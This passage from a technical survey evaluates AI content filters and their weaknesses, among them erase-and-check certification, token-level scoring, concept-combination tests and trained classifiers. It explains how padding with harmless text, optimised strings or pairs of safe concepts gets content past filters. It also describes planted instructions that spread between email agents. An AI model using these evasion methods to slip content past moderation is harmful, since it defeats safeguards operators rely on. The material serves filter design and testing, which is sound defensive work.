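Attackers can exploit a filter that takes such context into account by writing the same harmless-looking context around a banned request. How much an operator loses by ignoring context depends on the policy. A monotone filter would block little permitted text under a ban on naming competitors, which has few exceptions, but a lot under a ban on violent content with many exceptions for news and fiction.

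### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces erase-and-check, a way to prove that a filter for language-model prompts withstands a limited amount of added text. The method works with any filter that labels text harmful or safe. In its simplest form, it checks the full prompt, then erases tokens one at a time from the end, checking after each erasure, until it has erased d tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

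To prove this, suppose the filter blocks a prompt P, and someone adds up to d tokens to the end of it. One of the shortened versions is then exactly P, so the method blocks the longer prompt too. This holds whatever the added tokens are, even if the attacker knows everything about the filter.

The same argument works for text added elsewhere, but the method then has to try many more erasures. For a prompt that is 100 tokens long after the additions, the numbers are:

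| Where the added tokens can be | Added tokens covered | Versions to check |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | 6 | about 1.3 billion |

For a prompt of n tokens, the number of checks grows in proportion to d for additions at the end, (nd)^k for k separate blocks, and n^d for scattered tokens. Using DistilBERT, a small language model trained as a classifier, Kumar and colleagues measured 0.30 seconds per prompt for one block of up to 30 tokens. Checking for scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds for two tokens, 4.59 for four and 28.11 for six, even though the test prompts were short.

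The guaranteed recall equals the filter's recall on harmful prompts with nothing added. This was 92% on 520 prompts with the language model Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 prompts with DistilBERT. The guarantee doesn't cover prompts that the filter already misses, reworded prompts, or additions longer than d.

Each extra check can also cause a false positive. The method labelled more than 97% of safe prompts correctly with Llama 2, and more than 98% with DistilBERT, when it erased up to 30 tokens from the end. Llama 2's accuracy fell faster when the added block could be anywhere, because the method had to check more versions of each prompt. DistilBERT stayed at 98.3%, probably because its training data included fragments of safe prompts labelled safe. The permitted examples used to validate a windowed filter should also include fragments, since partial sentences may score differently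 from complete ones.

Kumar and colleagues also tested variants that need less computation but give no guarantee. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions caught over 90% of altered prompts, in less than 0.03 seconds per prompt. Another variant, which repeatedly erases the token whose removal makes the prompt look most harmful, caught over 94% after nine rounds. But the altered prompts in these tests targeted DistilBERT itself, not the variants built around it, so these figures may overstate how well the variants would work against an attacker who adapts to them.

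Erase-and-check would also work with an embedding-similarity blocklist as the filter, but dilution can add hundreds or thousands of tokens. To guarantee a block however much text someone adds before and after a banned passage, the filter would have to check every unbroken stretch of the input. An input of n tokens has n(n + 1)/2 of these, which is 5,050 for 100 tokens and about 3.3 million for 2,550. Checking only the 50 windows in the earlier example is practical, but the exact banned passage may not be among them.

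### Matching individual tokens

A window can be as small as one token. In search, a method called late interaction keeps a vector for every token instead of pooling them. Chaffin and Sourty (2025), in *PyLate*, present software for training and running such models, which compare texts with an operation called MaxSim. Applied to a blocklist, it would find the best match in the input for each token of an entry and add up the results:

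score(c, x) = Σ_i max_j (c_i · x_j),

where c_i is the vector of the entry's i-th token and x_j that of the input's j-th token. Extra tokens in the input can only add candidates for each maximum, provided that they don't change the other tokens' vectors. In most encoders they do change them, so the protection is only partial.

Late interaction can also combine matches from unrelated parts of a long input, so a document that mentions a car on one page and a ferry on another could match "car ferry". Because the method was designed for search, an operator would have to test it on moderation data first. BERTScore, which also matches token vectors, did about as poorly as plain CLIP similarity on CoPro.

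*PurifyGen* (2025), which checks prompts for image generators token by token, is closer to a blocklist. According to the paper, a token's cosine similarity to banned concepts is unreliable by itself because its embedding can be close to both banned and clean concepts or to neither. *PurifyGen* therefore also measures each token's distance to a list of clean concepts and treats the token as risky if the banned list is at least as close. A windowed blocklist could similarly compare each window with permitted examples, which might prevent some false positives without letting text in other windows affect the result.

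Recent token-level moderation mostly uses trained classifiers. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), for example, describes a model that labels every token of a chatbot's answer as safe, unsafe or controversial while the chatbot is still writing. In tests of such filters, *NExT-Guard* (2026) counts a text as unsafe if the filter triggers at any point. Under this rule, text added after a banned passage cannot undo a trigger if the underlying model reads from left to right, because each token's score depends only on that token and the ones before it. Text added before the passage might still prevent a trigger.

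*Kelp* (2025) points out that a single wrongly flagged token can also stop a whole answer. *SentGuard* (2026) argues that judging fragments makes decisions unstable and causes frequent false positives, so it scores complete sentences instead. Another compromise is to average the token scores within a sliding window and take the highest average, one of several options that *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) considers. The table compares the options on two invented inputs of ten tokens each.

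| Token scores | Mean | Maximum | Highest three-token average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 0.9, the rest 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Three of 0.9 in a row, the rest 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Only the three-token average clearly separates a stray keyword from a suspicious phrase. Appending another 90 tokens that each score 0.1 lowers the two means to 0.11 and 0.12 but leaves the other columns unchanged.

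*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tests the sliding average and a design called MultiMax on long inputs to Google's Gemini models. MultiMax has several scoring units, takes the highest token score from each, and adds these scores together. It replaces a weighted average over all tokens, which was similar in form to Latent Guard's token weighting and triggered too often on long inputs. Taking the maximum also keeps harmless text from diluting the score of a short harmful passage.

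## Testing against combinations of permitted concepts

A website that permits dogs and boats but bans dogs on boats needs a filter that can detect both that a dog and a boat are present and that the dog is on the boat. A list of single concepts can't express either condition.

Single entries can score a permitted sentence higher than a banned one. In the toy model of dilution, suppose "dog" and "boat" have perpendicular vectors of length 1. A permitted sentence about a dog alone scores 1 against the entry "dog". A banned sentence about a dog and a boat scores only 0.71 against either entry, because each concept dilutes the other.

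### An entry for the combination

The obvious fix is an entry for the combination itself, E = (A + B)/√2. In the same toy model, where C and D are unrelated concepts at right angles to everything else, the scores are:

| Input | Embedding before scaling | Similarity to E | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog alone | A | 0.71 | permitted |
| A dog on a boat | A + B | 1.00 | banned |
| The same with one unrelated concept | A + B + C | 0.82 | banned |
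| The same with two unrelated concepts | A + B + C + D | 0.71 | banned |

For the last row, the dot product with E is 2/√2 and the length of the sum is √4 = 2, so the similarity is 1/√2, or 0.71. No threshold can block this diluted combination and still allow the dog alone, because a threshold of 0.71 or less blocks the dog and a higher one misses the combination.

Larger combinations have the same problem. If an entry combines k concepts, an input with only k − 1 of them scores √((k − 1)/k), and an input with all k plus m unrelated concepts scores √(k/(k + m)). For any k ≥ 2, adding two unrelated concepts to the full combination makes it score no higher than the incomplete one.

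An operator can do better in this model by keeping separate entries for A and B and requiring a match with both. The dog alone scores 1 against one entry and 0 against the other, so any threshold above 0 lets it through. The combination with two unrelated concepts scores 0.5 against each entry, so any threshold up to 0.5 catches it. The margin is narrower in practice because real encoders seldom give unrelated texts a similarity of 0.

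Requiring two matches still doesn't capture the relation. "The dog stayed on the boat while we sat on the pier" breaks the website's rule, but "The dog stayed on the pier while we sat on the boat" does not. The two sentences contain the same words, so a purely additive encoder gives them the same embedding. Every entry then scores them alike, so the AUC on such pairs is 0.5, and a classifier trained on the embedding could not separate them either. The usefulness of an entry like "a dog on a boat" therefore depends on how far real encoders depart from simple addition.

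### Does CLIP know which concepts belong together?

CLIP has a reputation for treating a caption as a "bag of words", ignoring word order. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* tested this with artificial pictures of two objects, each paired with two captions, such as "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere". CLIP chose the correct caption 50% to 56% of the time on three sets of pictures, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On SugarCrepe, a benchmark of real photographs, it chose correctly 62% of the time when the wrong caption was the right one with words swapped.

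However, the embeddings do contain information about which attribute belongs to which object. Simple classifiers correctly named a given object's attribute in at least 95% of cases when trained on picture embeddings, and in at least 99% when trained on caption embeddings. The picture result is more convincing, because when the researchers trained control encoders to recognise attributes without linking them to objects, the classifiers reached only 66% on pictures but still 85% on captions.

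Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, measured how additive CLIP's embeddings are. In artificial scenes with two objects, a sum of one vector per concept accounted for up to 84% of the variation in the text embeddings and 71% in the picture embeddings. Using one vector per object instead, such as one for "red cube", accounted for about ten percentage points more. After they subtracted the concept vectors, classifiers could still identify the objects in 99% of the texts and 85% of the pictures. CLIP therefore records which colour goes with which shape in a fairly small part of the embedding. Cosine similarity compares the whole embedding, so the concepts two scenes share can easily outweigh differences in how those concepts are paired.

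This is probably a limitation of CLIP's training, not of embeddings in general. Uselis and colleagues trained similar encoders from scratch on artificial scenes. These matched objects absent from training almost perfectly once training covered about half of the possible objects when there were 400, or about 30% when there were 2,500 or more. The successful encoders behaved as if they multiplied concept vectors as well as adding them.

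To see why multiplying helps, let red be 1, blue 3, cube 2 and sphere 5. "Red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere" both add up to 11. If the encoder multiplies within each object before adding, the first gives 1 × 2 + 3 × 5 = 17 and the second gives 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 11. The experiments used only synthetic data, so no one has yet shown that training on natural photographs would produce the same behaviour.

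### How well text encoders capture relations

Text encoders compare text with text, so they don't have CLIP's problem of matching words to pictures, and recent ones record who does what in a sentence. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reconstructed the embeddings of simple subject-verb-object sentences from the words and their roles. For two encoders, ModernBERT and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the reconstructions accounted for 94% to 97% of the variation, even for nouns in roles they had not held in training. But the words alone might account for most of that, as they do in CLIP, so the result doesn't measure how much the similarity changes when two nouns swap places.

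*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly and extended the method of *Sentence Smith* to more than 275 languages. An encoder had to score a non-English sentence as closer to its English translation than to an altered version of that translation. The alterations negated a statement, swapped who did what to whom, replaced a word with its opposite, or replaced it with a more general term. No encoder got every case right. Negation was the easiest alteration to detect, and the other three were about equally hard. Larger models built on text generators did no better than small encoders.

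Accuracy was also about 15% lower on paragraphs than on single sentences, even though the alteration changed only one sentence. Surrounding text apparently dilutes a relation much as it dilutes a banned word.

The evidence on negation is less consistent. *Sentence Smith* found it among the alterations most likely to fool an encoder, while *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) reports that only some encoders could tell negated sentences from harmlessly altered ones. In image-text encoders, *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that adding "not" shifts the text embedding in a fairly consistent direction, by about 31% of the embedding's length. As with CLIP's colours and shapes, the embedding captures the difference, but the usual comparison makes poor use of it.

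The most relevant test for a blocklist is *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), an audit of filters that use a similarity threshold to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. Frias compared sentences with reworded versions, some that kept the meaning and some that changed it, and matched the two groups on how many words they shared with the originals. Across nine encoder configurations, the AUC for telling the two groups apart ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. On complete reversals of meaning, the two best encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90. These figures are rough because each comparison used only ten pairs of each kind, but the choice of encoder clearly made a large difference.

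One of the filters was already used to check that rewritten instructions kept their original meaning. It approved all 56 instructions whose meaning had changed. One of these had changed from an order to withhold a study drug from patients with chest tightness to an order to give it, and its similarity to the original was 0.96. On a blocklist, the same weakness would cause false positives, because an entry for a dangerous instruction would also block the instruction not to follow it.

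### Unsafe combinations in image generators

The largest study of combinations so far concerns image generators. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, use the term "multi-concept compositional unsafety" for a set of concepts V that are each safe alone but produce an unsafe picture together. If F is 1 for safe content and 0 for unsafe content, and G(V) is the picture that the generator makes from the concepts, the definition is

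F(v) = 1 for every v in V, and F(G(V)) = 0.

A picture counts as a failure only if it shows all the concepts and is unsafe. Without that condition, a generator that drew only one of them, such as a dog, would count as safe.

Their test set, TwoHamsters, contains 51 pairs of concepts and about 20,000 prompts. Of these, 5,851 combine the two concepts of a pair and 11,702 contain one concept alone. A language model proposed pairs while playing people of different ages, faiths and occupations, and experts selected from its suggestions. The pairs fall into six categories:

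| Category | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Hate speech and discrimination | 14 |
| Violence and physical harm | 12 |
| Regulated goods and restricted activities | 9 |
| Societal harm and public crisis | 8 |
| Sexual exploitation and adult content | 5 |
| Harassment and defamation | 3 |

Three annotators checked the pictures and agreed substantially (0.73, where 1 is full agreement). Some labels are open to dispute. For example, the societal harm category includes ordinary pictures of disasters, which many operators would permit.

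Zhang and colleagues then ran eight filters on unsafe pictures from the generator FLUX.1 and on far fewer safe ones. The false positive rates in the table are calculated from the recall, precision and accuracy they report.

| Filter | What it checks | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T and Q16 together | prompt and picture | 92.1% | 35% |
| NSFW-T | prompt | 83.1% | 35% |
| Q16 | picture | 52.9% | 1% |
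| LLaVA-Guard | picture | 46.9% | 1% |
| PerspectiveVision | picture | 24.7% | 1% |
| MultiHeaded | picture | 21.5% | 1% |
| nsfw-I | picture | 0.6% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | picture | 0.0% | 0% |

The two filters with the highest recall also block about a third of the safe samples. Their precision is still about 96%, but only because the test had roughly twelve unsafe samples for every safe one. Among the filters with a tolerable false positive rate, the best catches only about half of the unsafe pictures.

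Stable Diffusion's filter is an embedding-similarity blocklist, but its score of zero is weak evidence of how it handles combinations, because most of the test covers subjects other than sex and nudity. The test set also appears, from the study's description, to have no safe pictures that show the same two concepts in a harmless relation, so a filter could do well by detecting both concepts, regardless of how they relate.

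Even so, the study offers some evidence for the additive model. In CLIP's embedding space, the unsafe pictures mostly lay near or between pictures of their separate concepts, and they were still close to the names of those harmless concepts. A blocklist entry that describes the harm explicitly may therefore be too far from the picture to match it.

Better generators produced the unsafe combination more often. FLUX.1 drew both concepts in 99% of the pictures and avoided the unsafe combination in under 2%. Stable Diffusion 1.4 avoided it in 59%, but mainly because it drew both concepts less than half the time. These rates come from an automated judge, whose ratings correlated well with people's on TwoHamsters (0.83) but only moderately on concept combinations it had not seen (0.49).

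### Resemblance does not settle authorisation

Sometimes the information that makes an input banned isn't in the input. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) studied this with AI agents, language models that carry out tasks such as answering email. An agent can pick up a planted instruction from an old message and pass it on to other agents. DonkeyRail, a public filter meant to stop this, flags a reply that resembles the retrieved messages too closely. It measures similarity by word overlap rather than embeddings, but it also relies on a threshold.

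In Xiao's experiment, the planted instruction was to do a harmless sum. A reply counted as spreading the instruction if the next two agents both did the sum with new numbers. Of 72 replies by one model, 19 spread the instruction, and DonkeyRail missed eight of those. DonkeyRail also flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies. In 68 of those 70, the user had asked the agent to quote a message or reuse a template.

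Raising the threshold didn't solve the problem. At a threshold that flagged none of one set of 192 legitimate replies, the filter caught only one of the 19 harmful replies. It also flagged 15 of another 192 legitimate replies, which answered new requests. The experiment used a single artificial task, so the rates may not apply elsewhere.

An embedding-based filter might catch more of the reworded instructions, but it could not determine whether the user had permission. Xiao showed this with 64 pairs of cases. Within each pair, the request, the retrieved contact details and the reply were identical, but the policy allowed sharing the details in one case and forbade it in the other. Any filter that takes only the text as input must classify both cases the same way, so it gets exactly half of them right. A check that also used the policy got all 128 right.

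### Building the test from matched pairs

A combination test needs pairs of inputs that contain the same concepts in a banned and a permitted relation. This differs from the rewording test, where the permitted twin replaces the banned concept with another one. For the ban on dogs on boats, with the entry "a dog on a boat", a set might look like this:

| | Close to the entry's wording | Far from the entry's wording |
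|---|---|---|
| Banned | "There is a dog on the boat and a man on the pier." | "Our terrier slept on deck all the way to Calais." |
| Permitted | "There is a dog on the pier and a man on the boat." | "Our terrier slept on the quay until the ferry from Calais came in." |

The tester should also include inputs with only a dog or only a boat, and versions of the banned inputs with unrelated material added. For picture filters, the pairs can show the same objects in different arrangements.

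Including both close and distant wordings matters because people tend to change only a word or two when they reverse a sentence's meaning, but almost every word when they paraphrase it. When Frias compared reversals that shared most of the original's words with paraphrases that shared hardly any, the AUC fell to between 0 and 0.04 for every encoder, which made them all appear to rate opposite meanings as more similar than matching ones. The same encoders scored 0.44 to 0.82 once the wording was balanced. An unbalanced test can also make a blocklist look better than it is, if the banned examples happen to be closer to the entry's wording than the permitted ones are.

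The results should include recall on the banned inputs and the false positive rate on their permitted twins, both at the live threshold. If the filter blocks 80% of the banned inputs, 76% of the twins and 1% of the inputs with a single concept, it detects dogs and boats together but hardly distinguishes how they are related. That would be good enough for a policy that bans any mention of the two together, but this policy depends on the relation.

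As in the rewording test, the tester should also count how often the banned input scores higher than its own twin. If this happens in about 50% of pairs, the encoder probably doesn't capture the relation, and a new threshold won't help.

Some combinations should stay out of set-up, and someone else should write part of the final test. Frias fitted a rule using both cosine similarity and word overlap. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two groups) was 75%, but it fell to 53%, barely better than guessing, on sentences from a separate writing session.

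### Entries for whole scenes

Adding a blocklist entry for the combination itself, such as "a dog on a boat", is the easiest repair and is worth trying when the policy bans only a few combinations. Testing it on the matched pairs will show whether it works with the encoder. Scoring the input in windows can remove some of the unrelated material, as long as both concepts fall in the same window.

Listing scenes does not scale to an open-ended ban, because somebody has to find the harmful combinations. A thousand permitted concepts form 499,500 pairs, most of them harmless. Zhang and colleagues point out that a meme or a news event can also give a harmful meaning to a previously harmless pair.

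A small amount of training can improve how a picture filter matches blocklist entries to pictures. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* trained one matrix to transform the text embeddings and left CLIP itself unchanged. The training data were pictures, their true captions, and copies of those captions with the words rearranged. On new artificial scenes, the share of correct choices between true and swapped captions rose from 50–58% to 94–97%. On SugarCrepe's swapped captions, it rose only from 62% to 74%.

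An operator could apply such a matrix to the stored entries once, so checking a picture would take no extra computation. The matrix made CLIP slightly worse at recognising single objects, so entries for single concepts should probably keep their original embeddings.

### Checks on the output

Some combinations appear only in the output. A user can upload a picture of one permitted concept and ask an image editor to add another. The upload and the request may each pass a filter, and only the finished picture contains both concepts. Zhang and colleagues tested three such editors and found that, of the edited pictures that contained both concepts, only 27% to 30% lacked the unsafe meaning.

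Such products therefore need an output check, but the filter results suggest that current picture filters would miss about half or more of these cases. The equivalent for agents is to check what an agent is about to do, such as which address it will send a file to, instead of how its message is worded.

Removing concepts from the generator is not a good substitute. Zhang and colleagues tried nine ways of suppressing ten of the pairs in the generator SDXL. The best method raised the share of prompts that produced no unsafe combination from 23% to 45%, partly because the generator drew both concepts less often. It also lowered SDXL's reliability at drawing unrelated concepts from 89% to 71%.

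### Models that judge the relation

A model that processes the whole text or picture can in principle tell a dog on a boat from a dog on a pier, but the evidence that existing models do this reliably is weak. LLaVA-Guard, a language model that evaluates pictures, caught 47% of the unsafe combinations. Frias tried a model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Its AUC was 0.83 on the first set of instructions but 0.53 on a set written separately.

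Training a filter on examples of unsafe combinations helps it catch them, but helps less with new combinations. After Zhang and colleagues trained two picture filters on half of TwoHamsters, recall rose from 21% to 91% for MultiHeaded and from 25% to 85% for PerspectiveVision. The training and test prompts could share pairs of concepts, however. When the test used only unseen pairs, recall was 68% for MultiHeaded and 70% for PerspectiveVision. MultiHeaded's F-score of 0.58 on the unseen pairs implies that about half of the pictures it flagged were safe.

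A judging model should receive the input, the policy, and information about who is asking and what they have permission to do. It does not have to read all the traffic. An operator could select its inputs with the rule that requires a match with both "dog" and "boat", which is poor at identifying how the concepts are related but takes little compute. The rule's thresholds should then be low, because the model can clear a harmless input that the rule flags but will never receive an input that the rule misses.

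## Training a classifier on the pooled embedding

The replacement for an embedding-similarity blocklist that needs the fewest extra resources is a small classifier trained on the same encoder's embeddings of labelled inputs. Each input still needs one pass through the encoder, as it does with a blocklist. Running the classifier usually takes no more computation than comparing the embedding with a long list of entries, so the main new requirement is labelled data.

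### What the classifier learns

A linear classifier computes

score(x) = w · f(x) + b

and blocks x when the score is at least 0. Here w holds one weight for each number in the embedding, and b is a constant. If embeddings have length 1, a blocklist with a single entry c is already a classifier of this form, with w = f(c) and b = −t. Training replaces the entry's direction with one that separates the labelled examples.

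Suppose the website that bans boats has an encoder that outputs three numbers, which measure how much a text is about the seaside, boats and garages. The entry "sailing boat" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0), because texts about sailing boats tend to be about the seaside too. The numbers are invented, and the last column leaves out b.

| Input | Policy | Embedding | Similarity to "sailing boat" | w · f(x) after one training step |
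|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a yacht race off the coast" | banned | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| "a boat in the garage" | banned | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| "a walk along the pier" | permitted | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| "a bike in the garage" | permitted | (0, 0, 1) | 0.00 | −0.20 |

No threshold on the similarity works, because the walk along the pier scores higher than the boat in the garage. Logistic regression, a common way to train a linear classifier, starts with every weight at 0 and therefore gives each input a 50% chance of being banned. Its first step moves w in the direction of the banned embeddings' sum minus the permitted embeddings' sum:

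(0.8, 1.2, 0.8) − (1, 0, 1) = (−0.2, 1.2, −0.2).

The seaside and the garage each appear on both sides, so they nearly cancel, leaving mainly boats. With these weights, any threshold between −0.20 and 0.56 classifies all four inputs correctly.

The cancelling depends on which examples the operator labels. If they had labelled only the yacht race and the bike, the same step would give w = (0.8, 0.6, −1). The walk along the pier would then score 0.80 and the boat in the garage −0.44, so the classifier would block the walk and allow the boat.

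A small neural network can also learn curved boundaries. This helps when the policy bans several unrelated subjects and no single plane separates them all from the permitted inputs.

### What pooling has already lost

A classifier that reads only f(x) cannot separate two inputs with the same embedding, however it is trained, as with the sentences about the dog, the boat and the pier. Real encoders usually preserve some of the difference between inputs, and training can give that difference more weight than cosine similarity does, as it did for the colours and shapes in CLIP's embeddings.

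More padding leaves a smaller trace. Suppose someone adds two paragraphs about tax to the yacht sentence, each with the same weight as the sentence in an additive encoder. In the toy model of dilution, the similarity to "sailing boat" falls from 1 to 0.45, and the classifier's score falls from 0.56 to 0.25. A threshold of 0.18, halfway between the banned and permitted examples, still blocks the text. If the two paragraphs are about garages instead, the similarity is again 0.45, but the score falls to 0.07 and the text is not blocked. Material from a permitted topic reduces the score further because the classifier has learned to lower the score for it.

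The arithmetic is especially plain when the encoder averages its token vectors x₁ to x_n, because

w · (x₁ + … + x_n)/n = (w · x₁ + … + w · x_n)/n.

The classifier's score before adding b is then the average of the tokens' scores, so harmless tokens can cancel out suspicious ones, as harmless words did in the good-word attacks on email filters.

### Cost and accuracy in a deployed system

This method needs little computation. The moderation classifier that Tan and colleagues built for Singapore's government takes the 3,072 numbers from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large as input and has 0.85 million parameters, which take up 3.2 megabytes. On an ordinary processor, it handles tokens about 60 times as fast as the embedding call does, and it retrains in under two minutes.

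In a pilot on 31,000 sentences, training a classifier of this kind took 60 seconds, while fine-tuning Llama Guard 3, a moderation model with eight billion parameters, took 16 hours on a data-centre graphics card. The classifier had an F-score of 82.9 on the team's own test set, compared with 82.1 for Llama Guard. On a public benchmark of Singaporean English, Llama Guard scored 89.8 and the classifier 85.8.

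The final system was trained on 26,207 texts, most of them comments from Singaporean forums. The labels came from the three language models, out of six candidates, that agreed best with human annotators. The source of the texts mattered far more than their number. Training on local comments alone gave an average F-score of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for public English datasets alone and 81.5 for both together.

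The choice of encoder also made a large difference. On the Singaporean English benchmark, the same classifier scored 88.1 with OpenAI's encoder and between 44.6 and 64.2 with five others. The ranking is less certain on the team's own test set. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B is ahead of OpenAI's encoder in the table, but OpenAI's did best according to the text. Three of the Qwen encoder's other four scores are identical to those of a Cohere encoder, so its row in the table may contain a copying error.

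*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) reports that Galinkin and Sablotny used the same design, pairing pretrained embeddings with standard classifiers, to detect jailbreaks. The paper contrasts their approach with classifiers that count words, which it found brittle on unfamiliar data.

### The export-control chatbot

Rzepka and colleagues compared a trained classifier with a similarity rule for their export-control chatbot. The chatbot answers questions such as which satellites the rules cover, and the researchers wanted to refuse everything else before it reached the expensive language model. Unlike in a blocklist, the stored examples are permitted queries and a new query gets through if it resembles them, so padding helps a user only if it makes the query more similar to the permitted topic.

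The researchers had just 86 permitted questions, written by an expert who handles such inquiries. They drew 86 off-topic ones at random from a Japanese safety benchmark and built two filters with each of five encoders:

- The centroid rule averages the 86 permitted embeddings into one vector C and refuses a query q when cos(f(q), C) is below a threshold. The threshold is the one that gave the highest accuracy on the 172 training questions.
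- The support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier. Training chooses the plane that leaves the widest gap between the permitted and off-topic examples.

All the test queries were off-topic; 34 were left over from the same benchmark and 336 came from another. The researchers prefixed each query with one to five terms drawn at random from 6,582 terms in an export-control handbook. The table shows the percentage of the 336 queries that each filter refused.

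| Encoder | SVM, one term | SVM, five terms | Centroid, one term | Centroid, five terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 98 | 51 | 99 | 100 |
| bge-m3 | 97 | 70 | 71 | 29 |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 98 | 68 | 55 | 9 |
| Japanese BERT | 96 | 64 | 71 | 58 |
| Japanese-English Sentence-BERT | 89 | 57 | 78 | 20 |

The SVM performed worse with every encoder, which is understandable because none of its off-topic training examples contained added export-control terms, so it was not trained to refuse queries that contain them. The training set was also very small. With 172 examples and embeddings of at least 768 dimensions, a hyperplane can almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. Perfect training accuracy would therefore be little evidence that the SVM had learned the topic.

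Rzepka and colleagues conclude that the centroid rule is significantly more robust to added keywords than the SVM, but their tables support this for only one of five encoders, bge-multilingual-gemma2. With that encoder, the centroid rule refused more queries at every number of terms on both test sets. With the other four, the SVM refused more in 38 of the 40 comparisons. The two exceptions were with Japanese BERT on the smaller test set, where the centroid rule refused three more queries out of 34 with four terms and seven more with five terms.

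Their explanation is that a centroid works as a "purity filter", because any added text, even on the right topic, pushes a query away from the tight cluster of real questions. The other rows don't support this as a general account of centroids. With multilingual-e5-large-instruct, refusals fell from 55% to 9%, so the added terms must have pulled most queries towards the centroid.

Even the 100% is hard to interpret, because all 86 permitted questions went into training and the study tested no new ones, so it has no false positive rate. A filter that refused every query would have produced the same row of 100s, and one that refused half of all legitimate questions might have too. If the purity explanation is right and extra terms push a query away from the centroid, a legitimate question that lists five controlled products might also land too far away and be refused. The two rules may have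 had different false positive rates, in which case comparing their refusals is little help in deciding which is better.

Cross-validation would have given a rough estimate of the false positive rate without any new data. The researchers could have trained the classifier ten times, each time leaving out about nine of the 86 permitted questions and testing on those. If the classifiers had refused none of the 86, the upper limit for the false positive rate would have been about 3/86, or 3.5%.

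The same gap affects their English test, for which they translated the 34 queries without adding any terms. Japanese BERT, which was trained only on Japanese, refused all of them under both rules, but it might well have refused an English question about export controls too.

The purity effect would be a disadvantage for a blocklist, because if the centroid came from banned examples, anything that pushed an input away from it would help the input get through. So the result for bge-multilingual-gemma2 is no reason to prefer a similarity rule for banned content. That encoder also took about ten times as long to run as Sentence-BERT on the researchers' laptop.

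### SafeGuider

SafeGuider checks prompts for image generators. Its classifier is a three-layer neural network that takes as input the 768-number vector CLIP's text encoder produces for the end-of-prompt token. *SafeGuider* reports that this token gathers information from all the other tokens, so its vector works as a pooled embedding. When the classifier flags a prompt, a second step removes tokens until the prompt looks safe, then generates an image from the rest.

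The labelled data consist of 19,860 prompts, about 80% of which were used for training. The permitted prompts are 9,275 captions of web images. The banned prompts are 8,585 that express harmful ideas in innocuous words and 2,000 that contain computer-optimised strings. The researchers compared SafeGuider with ten other defences: five text filters, Stable Diffusion's image filter, and four methods that change how the generator works. The table shows how the text filters performed on prompts from collections that SafeGuider was not trained on. The first four columns give the percentage of banned prompts that each filter missed.

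| Filter | I2P, sexual | I2P, other harms | Machine-reworded | Optimised strings | False positive rate, photo captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGuider | 5.5 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| GuardT2I | 25.5 | 33.7 | 6.5 | 11.0 | 47.7 |
| NSFW Text Classifier | 25.0 | 47.7 | 6.7 | 14.7 | 35.1 |
| Azure | 82.0 | 85.2 | 19.0 | 35.3 | 0.15 |
| AWS Comprehend | 85.0 | 89.0 | 24.0 | 63.0 | 1.25 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 91.0 | 97.4 | 33.0 | 70.2 | 1.0 |

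These results are very good, and the new attack collections make them more convincing than a test on held-out prompts from the training sources would. The permitted prompts are the weak point, because the training and test captions are all plain descriptions of photographs, whereas the I2P prompts come from people using image generators, who often add artists' names and styles. A classifier could therefore do well partly by distinguishing captions from generator prompts. Testing it on permitted prompts from the same users would show whether it does, and these are also the prompts the filter would receive in practice. The commercial services may have missed so much partly because their own policies are more lenient.

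The researchers also attacked the filter with full knowledge of how it works. At most 1.84% of the altered prompts both got past it and produced nudity, which appears to be four out of 218. They did not measure how recall changes with the amount of harmless text around a banned request. They also did not include a text-similarity blocklist, so the table doesn't show how much of SafeGuider's advantage comes from training on the embeddings rather than comparing them with blocklist entries.

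Latent Guard's developers did make that kind of comparison, and their trained blocklist outperformed a classifier on prompts from two outside sources.

### Disciplined Diffusion

Disciplined Diffusion combines a classifier with stored examples. It leaves CLIP's text encoder unchanged and trains a small network that maps the pooled embedding into a new space, where banned prompts should lie close together and away from permitted ones. It then finds the 11 banned and 11 permitted examples nearest to the prompt. A second small network turns the two sets of similarities into a safety score. An operator can add an example without retraining either network. For flagged prompts, the system still generates the picture but blurs the parts that most resemble the banned concepts.

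Because of the blurring, most of the main results don't measure the text filter alone. *Disciplined Diffusion* reports that the whole system removed 96.7% to 99.7% of the nudity that Stable Diffusion produced from four sets of prompts. It compares the system with Stable Diffusion 2.1, the original picture filter, and several methods that modify the generator or its encoder, but not with any other text filter.

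The most useful result for a blocklist operator is that, on one set of machine-altered prompts, the system removed 92.8% of the nudity with the network that reshapes the embeddings and 83.2% without it. This suggests that stored examples work better in a trained space than in CLIP's own. However, the figure in the main results is 99.5% for what appears to be the same set and system, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

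At its default setting, the filter flagged between 94% and 99% of the banned prompts. These rates have problems too:

- The paper does not identify the training prompts or give their number, so nobody can check whether the test attacks were new to the filter.
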